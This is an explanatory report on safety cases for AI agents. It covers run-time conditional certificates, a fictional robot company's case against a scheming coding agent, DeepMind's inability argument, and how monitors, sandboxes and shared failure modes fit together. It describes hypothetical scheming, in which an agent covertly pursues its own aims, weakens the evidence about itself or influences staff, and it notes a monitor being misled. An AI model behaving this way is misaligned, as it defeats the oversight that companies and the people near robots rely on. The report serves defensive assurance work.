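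Part of the work moves to run time because nobody can foresee every combination of conditions. Traditional methods rely on a complete understanding of the system and its environment. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes this understanding as hard to obtain for systems that adapt and so far impossible for systems that connect to unknown others. Experts still do the difficult part during development. According to *WAP* (2021), a paper on machine-readable safety information, they issue the certificate after strictly checking the safety argument by hand, with evidence for every guarantee. At run time, the computer only works out which of the approved guarantees applies, and software could do the same for an agent's sandbox.

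Certificates can depend on one another. In this invented example, a sensor supplier writes the first two rows and a truck maker writes the next two.

| Level | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Long range: they detect a stationary car 250 m away | Visibility is at least 400 m, and every sensor passes its self-test |
| Sensors | Short range: they detect a stationary car 100 m away | Visibility is at least 150 m, and the main sensors pass their self-tests |
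| Truck | Full speed: at up to 100 km/h, it can stop before a stationary car | The sensors guarantee long range, the brakes pass their self-test, and the road is not icy |
| Truck | Reduced speed: the same at up to 60 km/h | The sensors guarantee long or short range, the brakes pass their self-test, and the road is not icy |

The speeds follow from the stopping distance,

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of one second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the truck needs about 221 m to stop from 100 km/h and 86 m from 60 km/h. Each distance is shorter than the range at which the sensors guarantee to detect the car.

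When the truck drives into thickening fog and visibility drops from 500 m to 350 m, the sensors' long-range guarantee lapses and the short-range one replaces it. The truck loses its full-speed guarantee, but the conditions for reduced speed still hold, so it slows to 60 km/h. If visibility falls below 150 m, neither sensor guarantee holds and the truck has to stop somewhere safe. That fallback needs its own guarantee, with conditions such as working brakes and a usable shoulder.

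The truck takes about 6.6 seconds and 151 m to slow from 100 to 60 km/h, including the reaction time, and until it has slowed it is going faster than its remaining guarantee allows. This is why the long-range guarantee requires 400 m of visibility even though the sensors only have to see 250 m. The margin lets the sensors see far enough while the truck slows, provided the fog thickens gradually. It would not be enough if dense fog appeared suddenly, so the safety case needs a separate argument that such fog is rare on the route or that the truck gets a warning.

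These conditions resemble the railways' application conditions, but a railway installer confirms most of those once, before the line opens, while the truck has to check its conditions continuously.

### Trusting the check

One objection to these certificates is that the truck's safety now depends on an accurate visibility reading. If the reading is wrong, the truck will drive through fog at 100 km/h under a guarantee that looks valid. Waymo's experience lends this objection some support. In Atlanta the alerts came too late, and in Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs.

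A check can be much simpler than the task it protects. For example, engineers can compare a visibility sensor with good instruments on many foggy mornings, which is easier than testing everything a truck might meet in fog. This isn't true of closed lanes, because recognising an unusual arrangement of cones is one of the hard parts of driving. When a condition is that hard to detect, designers should use another source, such as the road authority's list of planned closures, or exclude a larger area that they can identify reliably.

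The check must also be able to keep working when the thing it checks fails. If the truck judged visibility with the camera it uses to find obstacles, a dirty lens might impair both. The signallers' screen in Wales had this weakness. An operator can make the check's accuracy a separate claim and track it with a safety performance indicator, such as how often the truck reports clear air while a nearby weather station reports fog.

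Researchers disagree about how much information the computer should have and how much it should control. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that autonomous systems need the safety case itself at run time, not just the guarantees, in a form they can evaluate. That would let a system trace a failed assumption to every claim that relies on it, but it would also make the checker larger and harder to trust. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes an evaluation that reports whether the safety case is still valid but does not take control of the system. The system may then use the report to return to a safe state. This separation limits the harm a faulty checker can do directly, but someone has to verify the system's response as carefully as the check, since the car in the April flood detected the water and drove on.

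Even a perfect check covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. If the truck's certificate did not list ice, the truck would keep its full-speed guarantee on a frozen bridge. Fleet-wide indicators can expose such an omission, because a count of near misses includes those with unforeseen causes, but they can do so only after some near misses have happened.

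## A published safety case for a coding agent at a robot company

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a draft safety case for a coding agent at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Dangerous code that the agent writes in RobotCorp's offices could injure someone in a customer's factory years later.

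Four people spent 12 weeks on the trial, playing the experts who write the safety case and the manager who relies on it. RobotCorp already had an adequate safety case for human-written code, so the team looked only at new risks from the agent's mistakes and from scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers or users do not share.

### The claim and the system boundary

The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, even if it is updated in that time. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The case includes harm at any point in the robots' lives, so the three months seem to refer only to the period when the agent writes code.

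The case divides the permitted risk among human malice, scheming and mistakes, in that order:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

Only the scheming branch has a developed argument. The team left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that it did not write, although mistakes are probably the most likely way for a coding agent to cause an accident. The numbers are also provisional. Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the draft assigns the whole scheming allowance to harm caused through the robots' code, leaving none for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's systems.

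| RobotCorp's position | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Assures it | The agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the checks on its code, the robots' physical protection, and monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems |
| Relies on it without assuring it | The base model as Google supplies it, the internet and wider network, RobotCorp's other departments, laws and regulators, and the manager who makes the decision |
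| Leaves it out of this argument | Misuse by people, the agent's mistakes, and RobotCorp's cybersecurity as a whole |

RobotCorp defines its configured agent by the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions. The definition doesn't explicitly mention the machine, the sandbox or the network. If a developer moved the agent from a managed server to a bare laptop and kept the other three settings, RobotCorp could still treat it as the agent covered by the safety case. This matters little for the robots' code, which has to pass the same checks wherever the agent wrote it, but much more for the claim that the agent cannot exploit RobotCorp's finance systems, because the laptop may give it access that the server did not.

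### Assurance 2.0

The team used Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly to counter authors' tendency to favour their own conclusions. In many safety cases, the lower claims make the higher one likely without guaranteeing it. Under Assurance 2.0, authors should close that gap wherever they can with a side claim, which needs its own support. For example, "the agent's code cannot send files out" and "the agent's tools cannot send files out" together imply "the agent cannot send files out" only if there is no third route. The side claim is that no third route exists, which a reviewer can then challenge.

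Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

K = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot act covertly in real use, and the evidence is that it failed a set of tests. As an invented example, a model without the ability might fail 95% of the time, and a model with it might fail 60% of the time because the tests differ from real work. K is then only about 0.23. If a model with the ability would fail just 5% of the time, K is 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to actual numbers, but the question behind the formula is the same.

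Authors must also search for defeaters and either answer each one or knowingly accept the doubt that remains. The method is not yet common. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that at most two of 19 practitioners in an earlier study named it as a way to gain confidence.

The RobotCorp case tested an addition to this method. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that the people relying on it do not understand. The addition requires the decision-maker to record which parts of the case they understand, which they take on trust and why that trust is justified. It also requires the case's writers to list their simplifications and ask whether each is close enough to the truth for the decision.

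### DeepMind's argument as a component

As a railway installer builds on a signalling product's safety case, the team tried to build on DeepMind's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
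2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise partly by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of the model's behaviour.

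*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the clarity of this structure but rates the evidence as weak support for claims about real use. It also reports that it was hard to tell which decision the argument supported. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, which suggests the release depended on it. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting that risk. The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, which is too strict if DeepMind meant it as research.

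The scope was unclear in ways besides the meaning of "internal deployment". DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers assumed a threshold of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The diagram of the argument ruled out severe harm of any kind, while the text mostly discussed scheming. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable event that would invalidate the argument sooner.

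Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, now includes a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it needs an assessment of the remaining risk before external or high-risk internal use. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the threshold's definition vague.

Barrett and colleagues give three reasons why RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's argument: DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, several defeaters were unresolved, and the harm threshold was far too high. An argument that rules out losses above $1 billion could still allow a $50 million loss or a robot killing one worker.

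The first reason would still apply even if DeepMind resolved every defeater and lowered the threshold. The first premise assumes Google's oversight, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that the supposed inability argument was really a control argument. RobotCorp would not get Google's reviewers, procedures and access rules by buying the model.

### The withdrawn claim about oversight

The first draft of RobotCorp's case adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight designed for people works equally well on AI. The team withdrew the assumption because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could show it to be false. They kept it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what had changed.

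The replacement claim is that RobotCorp's checks will stop or detect at least a stated share of harmful changes before they enter the robots' code, without too many false alarms. To test this claim, RobotCorp would plant harmful changes and count how many the checks catch. The claim also requires the checks to withstand an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. The checks therefore cover every change and run on systems the agent cannot alter, so they do not depend on a person outwitting the agent.

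The team cancelled four of the ten defeaters to the oversight argument because those four attacked the assumption that a human reviewer is a match for the agent. This is logically fair, but the doubts remain. People still review safety-relevant changes, so if they miss too much, the measured share will fall short of the target, which the team has not yet set. The claim also assumes that the different checks do not fail for the same reason, and the defeater that challenges this assumption is still open.

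The agent could also weaken the evidence about itself, since it writes tests and descriptions that would normally help show its code is safe. The draft gives this material no weight until someone confirms it independently. It also requires that the agent have no access to the safety case or the review process. At present only company policy forbids that access, and the draft acknowledges that a violation might go unnoticed.

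RobotCorp's second main safeguard is a set of physical limits on the robots that software cannot override. As an invented example, suppose that harmful code gets past the checks in one of every 200 three-month periods, and that the physical limits then fail to prevent unacceptable harm one time in 200. The risk would be 1 in 40,000 per three-month period, which is the limit for scheming. These safeguards are the main part of the scheming argument that does not depend on where the agent runs, and they would also protect people from the agent's honest mistakes. The draft still includes DeepMind's inability argument as a third support, but Barrett and colleagues expect to remove it.

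### Three timing problems

If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it will suspend the agent and withdraw its code. The team found three ways this response could come too late.

Harmful code could reach a robot in the time between detecting a problem and suspending the agent. The main safeguard is to check code before it enters the product, so that a slow investigation delays the software instead of endangering people. Some problems will still be found later, and the code will stay in the product until RobotCorp removes everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean. RobotCorp would then check the removed code again.

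A test on the first day is weak evidence about a more capable version that arrives a month later. Capability growth is likely because developers want their models to plan well and understand their surroundings, and these abilities also make scheming easier. RobotCorp therefore ties its safety claim to one configuration. After any change to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, the agent may propose code but not add it to the product until it passes the tests again.

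This rule is much more precise than DeepMind's four months, but it detects only changes to the configuration. One team member noted that the agent might become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers. This would not change any setting, so it would not trigger a new test. RobotCorp could reduce this risk by also repeating the tests at fixed intervals.

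Suspending the agent does not fix code already running on robots in customers' factories. A confirmed detection would therefore trigger an audit of every shipped version that contains the agent's work, and a recall if the audit fails. Another entry in the team's records contains doubts about whether this would work at scale. Barrett and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. They leave anything that the checks, the audit and the physical limits all miss to an analysis of remaining risk.

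This third problem is the hardest for any safety case that RobotCorp might have to withdraw. The company can withdraw its claim about the agent in a day, but people may work beside robots running the agent's code for another ten years. Before the first robot ships, RobotCorp therefore needs a record of which robots contain that code.

### A smaller decision, and missing evidence

The team could not make a convincing case for deployment, so it first limited the agent to the product development team. It then changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on the safeguards and evidence, leaving deployment to a later meeting. This is a sensible use of an unfinished safety case, since the company can stop the work at any time. But the team did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity, which the manager would need to decide on funding as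 well as deployment.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the case. The evidence for the new checks is marked "to be gathered", and the branch on physical limits lists no evidence. The case was too immature for an analysis of confidence or remaining risk. The team designed tests of the manager's understanding, such as finding an error that an expert had planted in the safety case, but nobody took them. The trial therefore shows how one might organise such a case, but provides little evidence about whether a real company could meet the 1 in 10,000 target.

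Their main finding is that the added questions about understanding improved the engineering. Some of the examples are persuasive. For example, when the team compared its draft with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer, it noticed it had ignored the possibility of an agent influencing staff or helping an outsider gain access. But no second team worked on the same problem without the added questions, and Bloomfield, who devised the method, also took part in the trial. An ordinary hazard analysis by experienced engineers might have found the same gaps.

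### The document that developers do not supply

Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers need a component safety case, a document about the model that they can build into their own argument. Makers of industrial electronics, car parts, railway signals and hospital software supply such documents, but developers of the most advanced AI models do not. An inability argument that assumed no oversight would be the most useful kind, but it will probably become untenable for the most capable models. An argument that the model is trustworthy in every setting would also serve, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Each customer must therefore design its own safeguards and prove that they work.

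The table combines their recommendations with those of the external review.

| The document should contain | What RobotCorp could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and whether the claim covers its tools, memory and guardrails | Check that its own agent is the one the claim describes |
| Application conditions, including any oversight that the claim assumes | Decide whether it can provide that oversight |
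| The level of harm that the claim rules out, and the doubts that remain | Compare that level with its own limit of $10 million |
| Known kinds of failure and how often they occur | Decide which failures its checks and physical limits must handle |
| Results of capability tests, with the design and configuration of each test | Decide how capable an adversary its safeguards must withstand |
| The events that end the claim, such as a model update | Know when to stop the agent from adding code |

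Developers may object that some of this information is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. The review suggests that developers state what evidence exists and what it supports, then show the evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled access. This access would help a regulator or a large customer more than a small robot company, which may have nobody qualified to read the evidence. A general model might also need a very long list of conditions. Even a short document covering only coding agents would have been a better starting point for RobotCorp than an argument about Google's own offices.

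Developers' current policies give them little reason to write a safety case for a coding agent at a robot company. Under Google's 2026 framework, a model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk, and the assessment includes a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. Those levels concern severe harm such as large cyberattacks. A coding agent could be far below all of them and still write code that makes a robot arm move when it should stop.

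## Ways to write one safety case for several platforms

RobotCorp needed a safety case for one configuration of one agent. A company whose agent runs on several platforms also has to decide how many safety cases to write and how much they should share. It can write one case for the weakest platform, write a separate case for each platform, combine a common core with a module for each platform, or use claims that switch when conditions change.

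### An agent on three platforms

To compare these options, consider an invented coding agent that makes 100 harmful attempts in every million sessions. A monitor misses 20% of them and stops the rest. When the monitor misses one, isolation may still prevent the harm. Isolation fails in 1% of attempts on platform A (a virtual machine), 10% on platform B (a light sandbox) and 100% on platform C (a laptop with no sandbox). The company accepts at most 3 harms per million sessions.

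If the monitor and the isolation fail independently, then

harms per million sessions = 100 × 0.20 × P(isolation fails).

| Platform | Isolation fails | Harms per million if failures are independent | Most harms possible without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| C | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The last column does not assume that the safeguards fail independently. Harm requires both to fail, so it cannot be more common than the rarer of the two failures. On platform B, isolation fails in 10 of the 100 attempts. If the monitor misses those same ten, all ten cause harm. Platform A is within the limit even in the worst case, and platform C is always over it. The claim for platform B depends on the safeguards failing independently, and the failure rates alone give no reason to believe they do.

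*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents, combines the layers of protection around an agent with the chain rule of probability, which also underlies the formula for the signallers' check in Wales. For two safeguards that back each other up, it gives

P(both fail) = P(monitor misses) × P(isolation fails, given that the monitor missed).

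The company therefore needs to know how often isolation fails among the attempts that the monitor misses. If the two safeguards failed independently, this rate would be 10% on platform B. The limit allows up to 15%, since 100 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 3, so even a mild tendency to fail together would make the claim false. Such a tendency is realistic because safeguards can share a weakness. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors accepted the same false description of a test environment as the model it was reviewing.

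The company could measure this by planting harmful test attempts. If the true share is 10%, it would need about 300 attempts that the monitor misses to have an 80% chance of ruling out a share of 15% with 95% confidence. Since the monitor misses a fifth of attempts, the company would have to plant about 1,500.

A single average across the platforms would be simpler to report. If 70% of sessions run on A, 25% on B and 5% on C, and failures are independent, the average is

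0.70 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.64 harms per million.

This is well below the limit, although sessions on C average nearly seven times the limit and cause about 60% of the harm. If the mix becomes 60% on A, 25% on B and 15% on C, the average rises to 3.62 without any change to the agent or the platforms. With B's share fixed at 25%, the average passes the limit once C's share exceeds about 12%.

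An average across platforms suits some purposes, such as estimating the total harm an insurer should expect. It assumes a particular usage mix, which someone has to track. But the average doesn't measure the risk to the files of a developer on platform C, so a safety case for all three platforms also needs a claim that is true on each one.

### Four forms of the top claim

Lee and colleagues call a claim "constrained" if it holds only within stated operating limits. One of their examples is the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. Such a claim needs evidence that the system is safe within the limits and that something enforces them. The four ways of structuring a safety case constrain the top claim differently.

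| Structure | Top claim for the example agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One case for the weakest platform | The agent causes at most 3 harms per million sessions on every supported platform, even without isolation | The claim is false, because sessions on C cause 20 |
| A separate case for each platform | The agent causes at most 3 harms per million sessions on platform A (and similarly for B and C) | True for A, dependent on independence for B, false for C |
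| A common core with platform modules | The agent causes at most 3 harms per million sessions wherever isolation fails in at most 15% of the attempts that the monitor misses | A meets the condition, B needs a test, and C cannot meet it |
| Claims that switch | The agent causes at most 3 harms per million sessions while a check confirms an approved platform, and otherwise it cannot run commands | A has the full agent, B has it if the test succeeds, and C has a restricted one |

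### One case for the weakest platform

This case relies only on safeguards that every platform has. It takes the least work to write and maintain, and it stays valid when a user moves between supported platforms. Because the case cannot rely on isolation, the monitor could miss at most 3% of harmful attempts, compared with 20% at present. If the company cannot build such a monitor, it has to stop supporting platform C, which would leave B as the weakest platform. Users on platform A also get a weaker guarantee than their virtual machine could justify.

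The platform that is weakest in one respect may not be weakest in others, and overlooking this is the typical error. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, limited the damage the agent's code could do but also hid its activity from companies' security software. A light sandbox might contain the code less well but leave its activity visible. An author can write the safety case for a hypothetical platform that has the weakest version of each safeguard found on any supported platform. This platform may not match any real machine, but a claim that holds for it should hold for all the supported ones, unless the safeguards interact.

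A single case works best when the main safeguard is the same everywhere. For example, RobotCorp checks code before it enters the product, wherever the agent wrote it. A single case also suits a maker that cannot find out where its customers run the agent.

### A separate case for each platform

Writing a separate case for each platform allows the strongest claim on each, and a user has to read only one case. The main drawback is the amount of work. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) report in *I came, I saw, I certified* that engineers usually write safety cases by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and must establish safety again when the operating context changes. They mention a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that was 200 pages long.

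A company would write the first of three such documents, then copy and edit it for the other two. The typical error is to change the platform's name but keep a test result from the old platform. The copies can also become inconsistent later. If an update makes the monitor worse, someone may correct the miss rate in two cases and forget the third.

Reusable argument templates, called safety case patterns, can reduce the work, but Sivakumar and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes tested them only on simple examples, such as part of a case for a simplified airbag controller. A template also cannot supply the evidence for a new platform.

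Separate safety cases make sense for two or three platforms that have little in common, particularly if different teams run them. An agent in a company's cloud and the same agent on a factory robot would probably need separate cases, because most of the hazards would differ.

### A common core with platform modules

When platforms share most of their safeguards, a company can argue the common part once and connect it to a short module for each platform. The connection needs to be explicit, or an unstated assumption about one platform may end up in the core. McGeorge and Glomsrud make it explicit with assume-guarantee contracts, a method from computer science. A contract has the form

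K = (assumptions, guarantee).

A component satisfies the contract if it provides the guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. Everything outside the component counts as its environment, including the other components. For the example agent, the core could have this contract:

- **Assumption 1:** The agent makes at most 100 harmful attempts per million sessions.
- **Assumption 2:** The monitor misses 20% of those attempts.
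- **Assumption 3:** Isolation fails in at most 15% of the attempts that the monitor misses.
- **Guarantee:** The agent causes at most 3 harms per million sessions.

McGeorge and Glomsrud divide the safety case into two kinds of module. A component module contains the argument from a component's assumptions to its guarantee. A refinement module shows that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumptions. The core's component module is a single multiplication, and most of the difficulty is in the refinement modules, which connect each platform to assumption 3.

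Platform A's module guarantees that isolation fails in at most 1 of 100 attempts. The monitor misses 20 of the 100. Even if the one failure is among those 20, isolation fails in only 5% of them, so assumption 3 holds without assuming that isolation failures and monitor misses are independent. Platform B's module guarantees at most 10 failures in 100 attempts. All 10 could be among the 20 that the monitor misses, a failure rate of 50%, so the refinement module for B needs the results of the planted attempts. No refinement module can connect platform C to the core.

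The typical error is to treat a platform's guarantee as satisfying one of the core's assumptions when the two cover different things. Platform B's 10% doesn't show that the core's limit of 15% is met, because the 10% is a share of all attempts and the 15% is a share of the attempts that the monitor misses. The same error can occur with wording. A platform module's guarantee that "the agent has no network access" might cover only the agent's shell commands, while the core's assumption also covers its tools.

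The main benefit is that after a change, the company can reuse any module whose assumptions are unaffected without checking it again. McGeorge and Glomsrud arrange the contracts so that the argument for the whole system never refers to a particular component. If the company replaced platform B's sandbox, it would therefore have to revise that platform's module and refinement module, but not the core.

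Modules also help when a product has many variants. McGeorge and Glomsrud describe how engineers can assure each component and each connection once, then combine the results for any variant. For example, an agent that could run on four operating systems, in three sandboxes and with five sets of tools would have 60 combinations but only 12 components. Assuring the connections adds work, and a sandbox that behaves differently on each operating system needs a separate argument for each. The method still saves a lot of work if most connections are the same across many combinations. McGeorge and Glomsrud illustrate it with an abstract example and do not measure how much work it saves.

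They also recommend structuring the safety case like the system it covers. For an agent, the monitor, the sandbox and the tools might each have a module, so an engineer who updates the sandbox knows which module to review first. They advise limiting the safety case to argument and putting project plans and descriptions of methods in other documents. This should keep the modules short enough for people to read before they approve a change.

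An author can decide what belongs in the core by using Lee and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and control-based limits. An intrinsic limit is part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. A control-based limit comes from the design around the model, such as a filter or a ban on internet access. Refusals produced by a filter count as control-based, even though the user may see no difference. An intrinsic limit can go in the core because it moves with the model, but a filter belongs there only if it runs the same way on every platform.

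The monitor in the example needs the same scrutiny. If it runs on the company's servers and receives complete records from every platform, its miss rate can stay in the core. If it runs on the user's machine, or if some platforms hide activity from it, each platform's module has to include its own miss rate. Contracts alone don't reveal when a claim has been wrongly placed in the core. McGeorge and Glomsrud rely on people who know the system to check that the contracts include every assumption that matters.

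Tools are the component that customers change most often. To reduce the resulting work, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that the makers of the modules behind an agent's tools supply guarantees with them. The company would combine these guarantees to establish many of the assumptions for its own deployment. The paper also warns that an agent can comply with its formal limits and still cause harm. For example, a record may show a payment within budget when the service has charged extra fees. Someone still needs evidence that the record matches what the service does.

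A core with modules suits an agent that runs on many similar platforms, or whose parts have different owners. It takes more planning than the other structures and may not be worth the effort for two platforms that will never change. The guarantees that pass between modules resemble the railways' application conditions, so a company that already manages such conditions has much of what it needs to use this structure.

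### Claims that switch with checked conditions

With the structures described so far, someone must decide in advance which claim applies to a machine. Where conditions change during use, software can decide instead, as it does with conditional certificates for automated vehicles. Lee and colleagues describe a similar "envelope-constrained" claim, that a system is safe while it stays within tested limits and moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left them.

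For the example agent, a program could check the platform before each session. On platform A, the agent would have all its abilities. On platform B, it would have them only while the test of joint failures was up to date. On any other platform, it could read code and suggest changes but not run commands. Finding a fallback is usually easier for a coding agent than for a truck, because the agent can stop at almost any time, though not, for example, halfway through reorganising a database.

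The drawback is that the company needs evidence for every claim the software might select, as well as for the check and the fallback. Experts also have to approve every set of conditions in advance, as *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) notes, and each added condition can multiply the number of combinations.

When the software cannot tell whether a condition applies, it should assume that it does if the condition adds a requirement, and that it doesn't if the condition relaxes one. The typical error is to treat any unknown condition as if it did not apply. Suppose the company requires a person to approve each command whenever the agent runs in the weaker sandbox. If the software fails to detect which sandbox is running and therefore skips the rule, the agent could run unapproved commands in the weaker sandbox.

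*Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) studied this error in the automated systems that build and test software. When its checker treated unknown conditions as inactive, an unresolved requirement disappeared. The strict version, however, authorised none of the 160 runs in the main evaluation, because no independent record confirmed which revision of the code each run had executed. Unless a company starts keeping such records before it adopts strict rules, its agent will never leave the restricted mode.

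*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes an early prototype for agents that manage computing infrastructure. The system admits an agent's proposed action on the basis of a signed certificate that links measurements of the system, the policies in force and the results of checking tools. Operators can revoke certificates. The signatures make the record hard to alter afterwards, but they cannot show that the right checks were used.

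Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety-case claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Most companies could sensibly start by writing a core safety case with modules and adding a run-time check for one or two decisive conditions, such as whether the sandbox has started.

### The weakest-link rule

With any of these structures, a company may have excellent evidence on one point and almost none on another. Singh and colleagues propose a rule that prevents the good evidence from hiding the gap. They grade evidence on 15 dimensions, including containment, timing and reproducibility, as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. If the evidence is too unclear to grade, it counts as Absent. The highest grade that a deployment claim D can receive is

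L(D) = min e(d), over every dimension d in Rel(D).

Here e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the argument. The claim can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it requires.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that does well on tests with simulated websites and tools. The tests produce complete records that others can reproduce, so the evidence is Strong on observability and reproducibility. But the tests contain no evidence that permission limits would hold for people's real accounts, so containment is Absent. The claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts is therefore graded Absent overall, and running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not change the grade. A developer can still claim that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools.

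The grade limits what a developer may claim and has no direct connection to the probability of harm. Even strong grades on every dimension do not prove that a claim is true, because the dimensions may interact.

The rule works well when the failure of any one piece of evidence would ruin the argument. It is harder to apply to safeguards that back each other up. Suppose the company's limit is 25 harms per million sessions, and it treats the evidence for the monitor and the evidence for isolation as two dimensions. On platform B, the monitor alone would keep the number to at most 20, and isolation alone would keep it to at most 10. The claim would still be true if only one of them failed, so on a literal reading neither belongs in Rel(D). The company could have no evidence for either safeguard and still receive a Strong grade because of its other evidence.

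Adding both safeguards to Rel(D) would be too strict. Weak evidence for the monitor would then limit the grade to Weak, although isolation is enough by itself and may have Strong evidence. A better repair is to add one requirement, "at least one of the two safeguards works as stated", and give it the better of the two grades:

e(pair) = max(e(monitor), e(isolation)).

This repair is suitable only when each safeguard would be enough alone. With the original limit of 3, neither is enough on platform B, so evidence for the monitor, for isolation and about joint failures is all necessary, and the original rule applies to all three. If nobody has tested joint failures, the claim for platform B is Absent, however well the company has tested each safeguard separately. On platform A, isolation alone keeps harm to 1 per million, so the evidence for the monitor is unnecessary. The rule therefore gives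 sensible results in this example, but only after someone has calculated what each safeguard contributes.

Singh and colleagues partly anticipate this problem when they discuss protective devices such as hardware interlocks. They accept that such a device can make some evidence about the software unnecessary, but only if the safety argument no longer depends on that software. This is good advice about independence, but it does not cover how to grade two imperfect safeguards that meet the limit only when combined.

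### A record for each assumption

Platform B's claim depends on an assumption about joint failures, which could stop being true after any update. The company therefore needs a record that identifies the assumption and tells people what to do if it fails. Gohar and colleagues offer a useful starting point in their Defeater Cards. Each card has an identifier, a version, a date and a status. It then answers six questions about a doubt:

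- **What** claim or evidence does it affect?
- **Why** does it matter, and what does that reasoning assume?
- **Who** raised or reviewed it, and with what expertise?
- **When** does it arise, and what triggers it?
- **Where** in the system, and under which operating conditions, does it apply?
- **How** will people monitor it or reduce it, and what risk will remain?

One of their cards concerns the same kind of assumption as platform B's. The safety case for a small drone assumed that using several sensors to detect other aircraft provided redundancy. When individual sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The card proposes a change to the camera's control system but notes that this is not available on every airframe. Without that note, a reader might think the change solved the problem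 for the whole product line.

The cards are largely untested by others. Gohar and colleagues discuss two examples in detail and have published twelve more cards, but have not yet studied how other engineers use them. They also warn that a team could fill in cards for minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. Many published doubts only raise the possibility that something doesn't work, which is too vague to help.

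A card records who contributed to the analysis and when someone identified the doubt, but the template has no field for who must act or when the evidence expires. Both matter for a claim about a platform that keeps changing, so the invented entry below adds them.

| Field | Entry for platform B |
|---|---|
| Wording | Isolation fails in at most 15% of the harmful attempts that the monitor misses |
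| Platform and version | Platform B, with sandbox 4.2, monitor 2.1 and the standard tool list |
| Owner | The manager of platform B, who has authority to stop the agent there |
| Evidence | In a test on 12 November, the monitor missed 300 planted attempts, and isolation failed in 29 of them |
| Check | Before each session, compare the versions and settings with those in the test |
| Expiry | 12 February, or any change to the sandbox, monitor or tool list if that comes first |
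| Action on failure | Withdraw the claim for platform B, restrict the agent to suggesting changes, and review sessions since the last successful check |

The claim's wording has to allow for an observation that would show it to be false. "Isolation is adequate" is too vague, because people could disagree about it after seeing the same results. The evidence in the entry gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 13%, slightly under the 15% limit. If the test had found 40 failures in 300, the measured rate would still have been below 15%, but the test would not have ruled out a true rate above it.

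The check before each session would miss a new kind of harmful attempt that defeats both safeguards, so the entry also needs an expiry date, after which the company repeats the test with new attempts.

The company needs such a record only for assumptions whose failure would change a claim. It can list the identifiers in a table of platforms, like seL4's, to show which assumptions support each guarantee.

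AI developers' policies are seldom this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores involve judgement and cover only what companies had written down, so actual practice may be better, although outsiders cannot check unwritten conditions.

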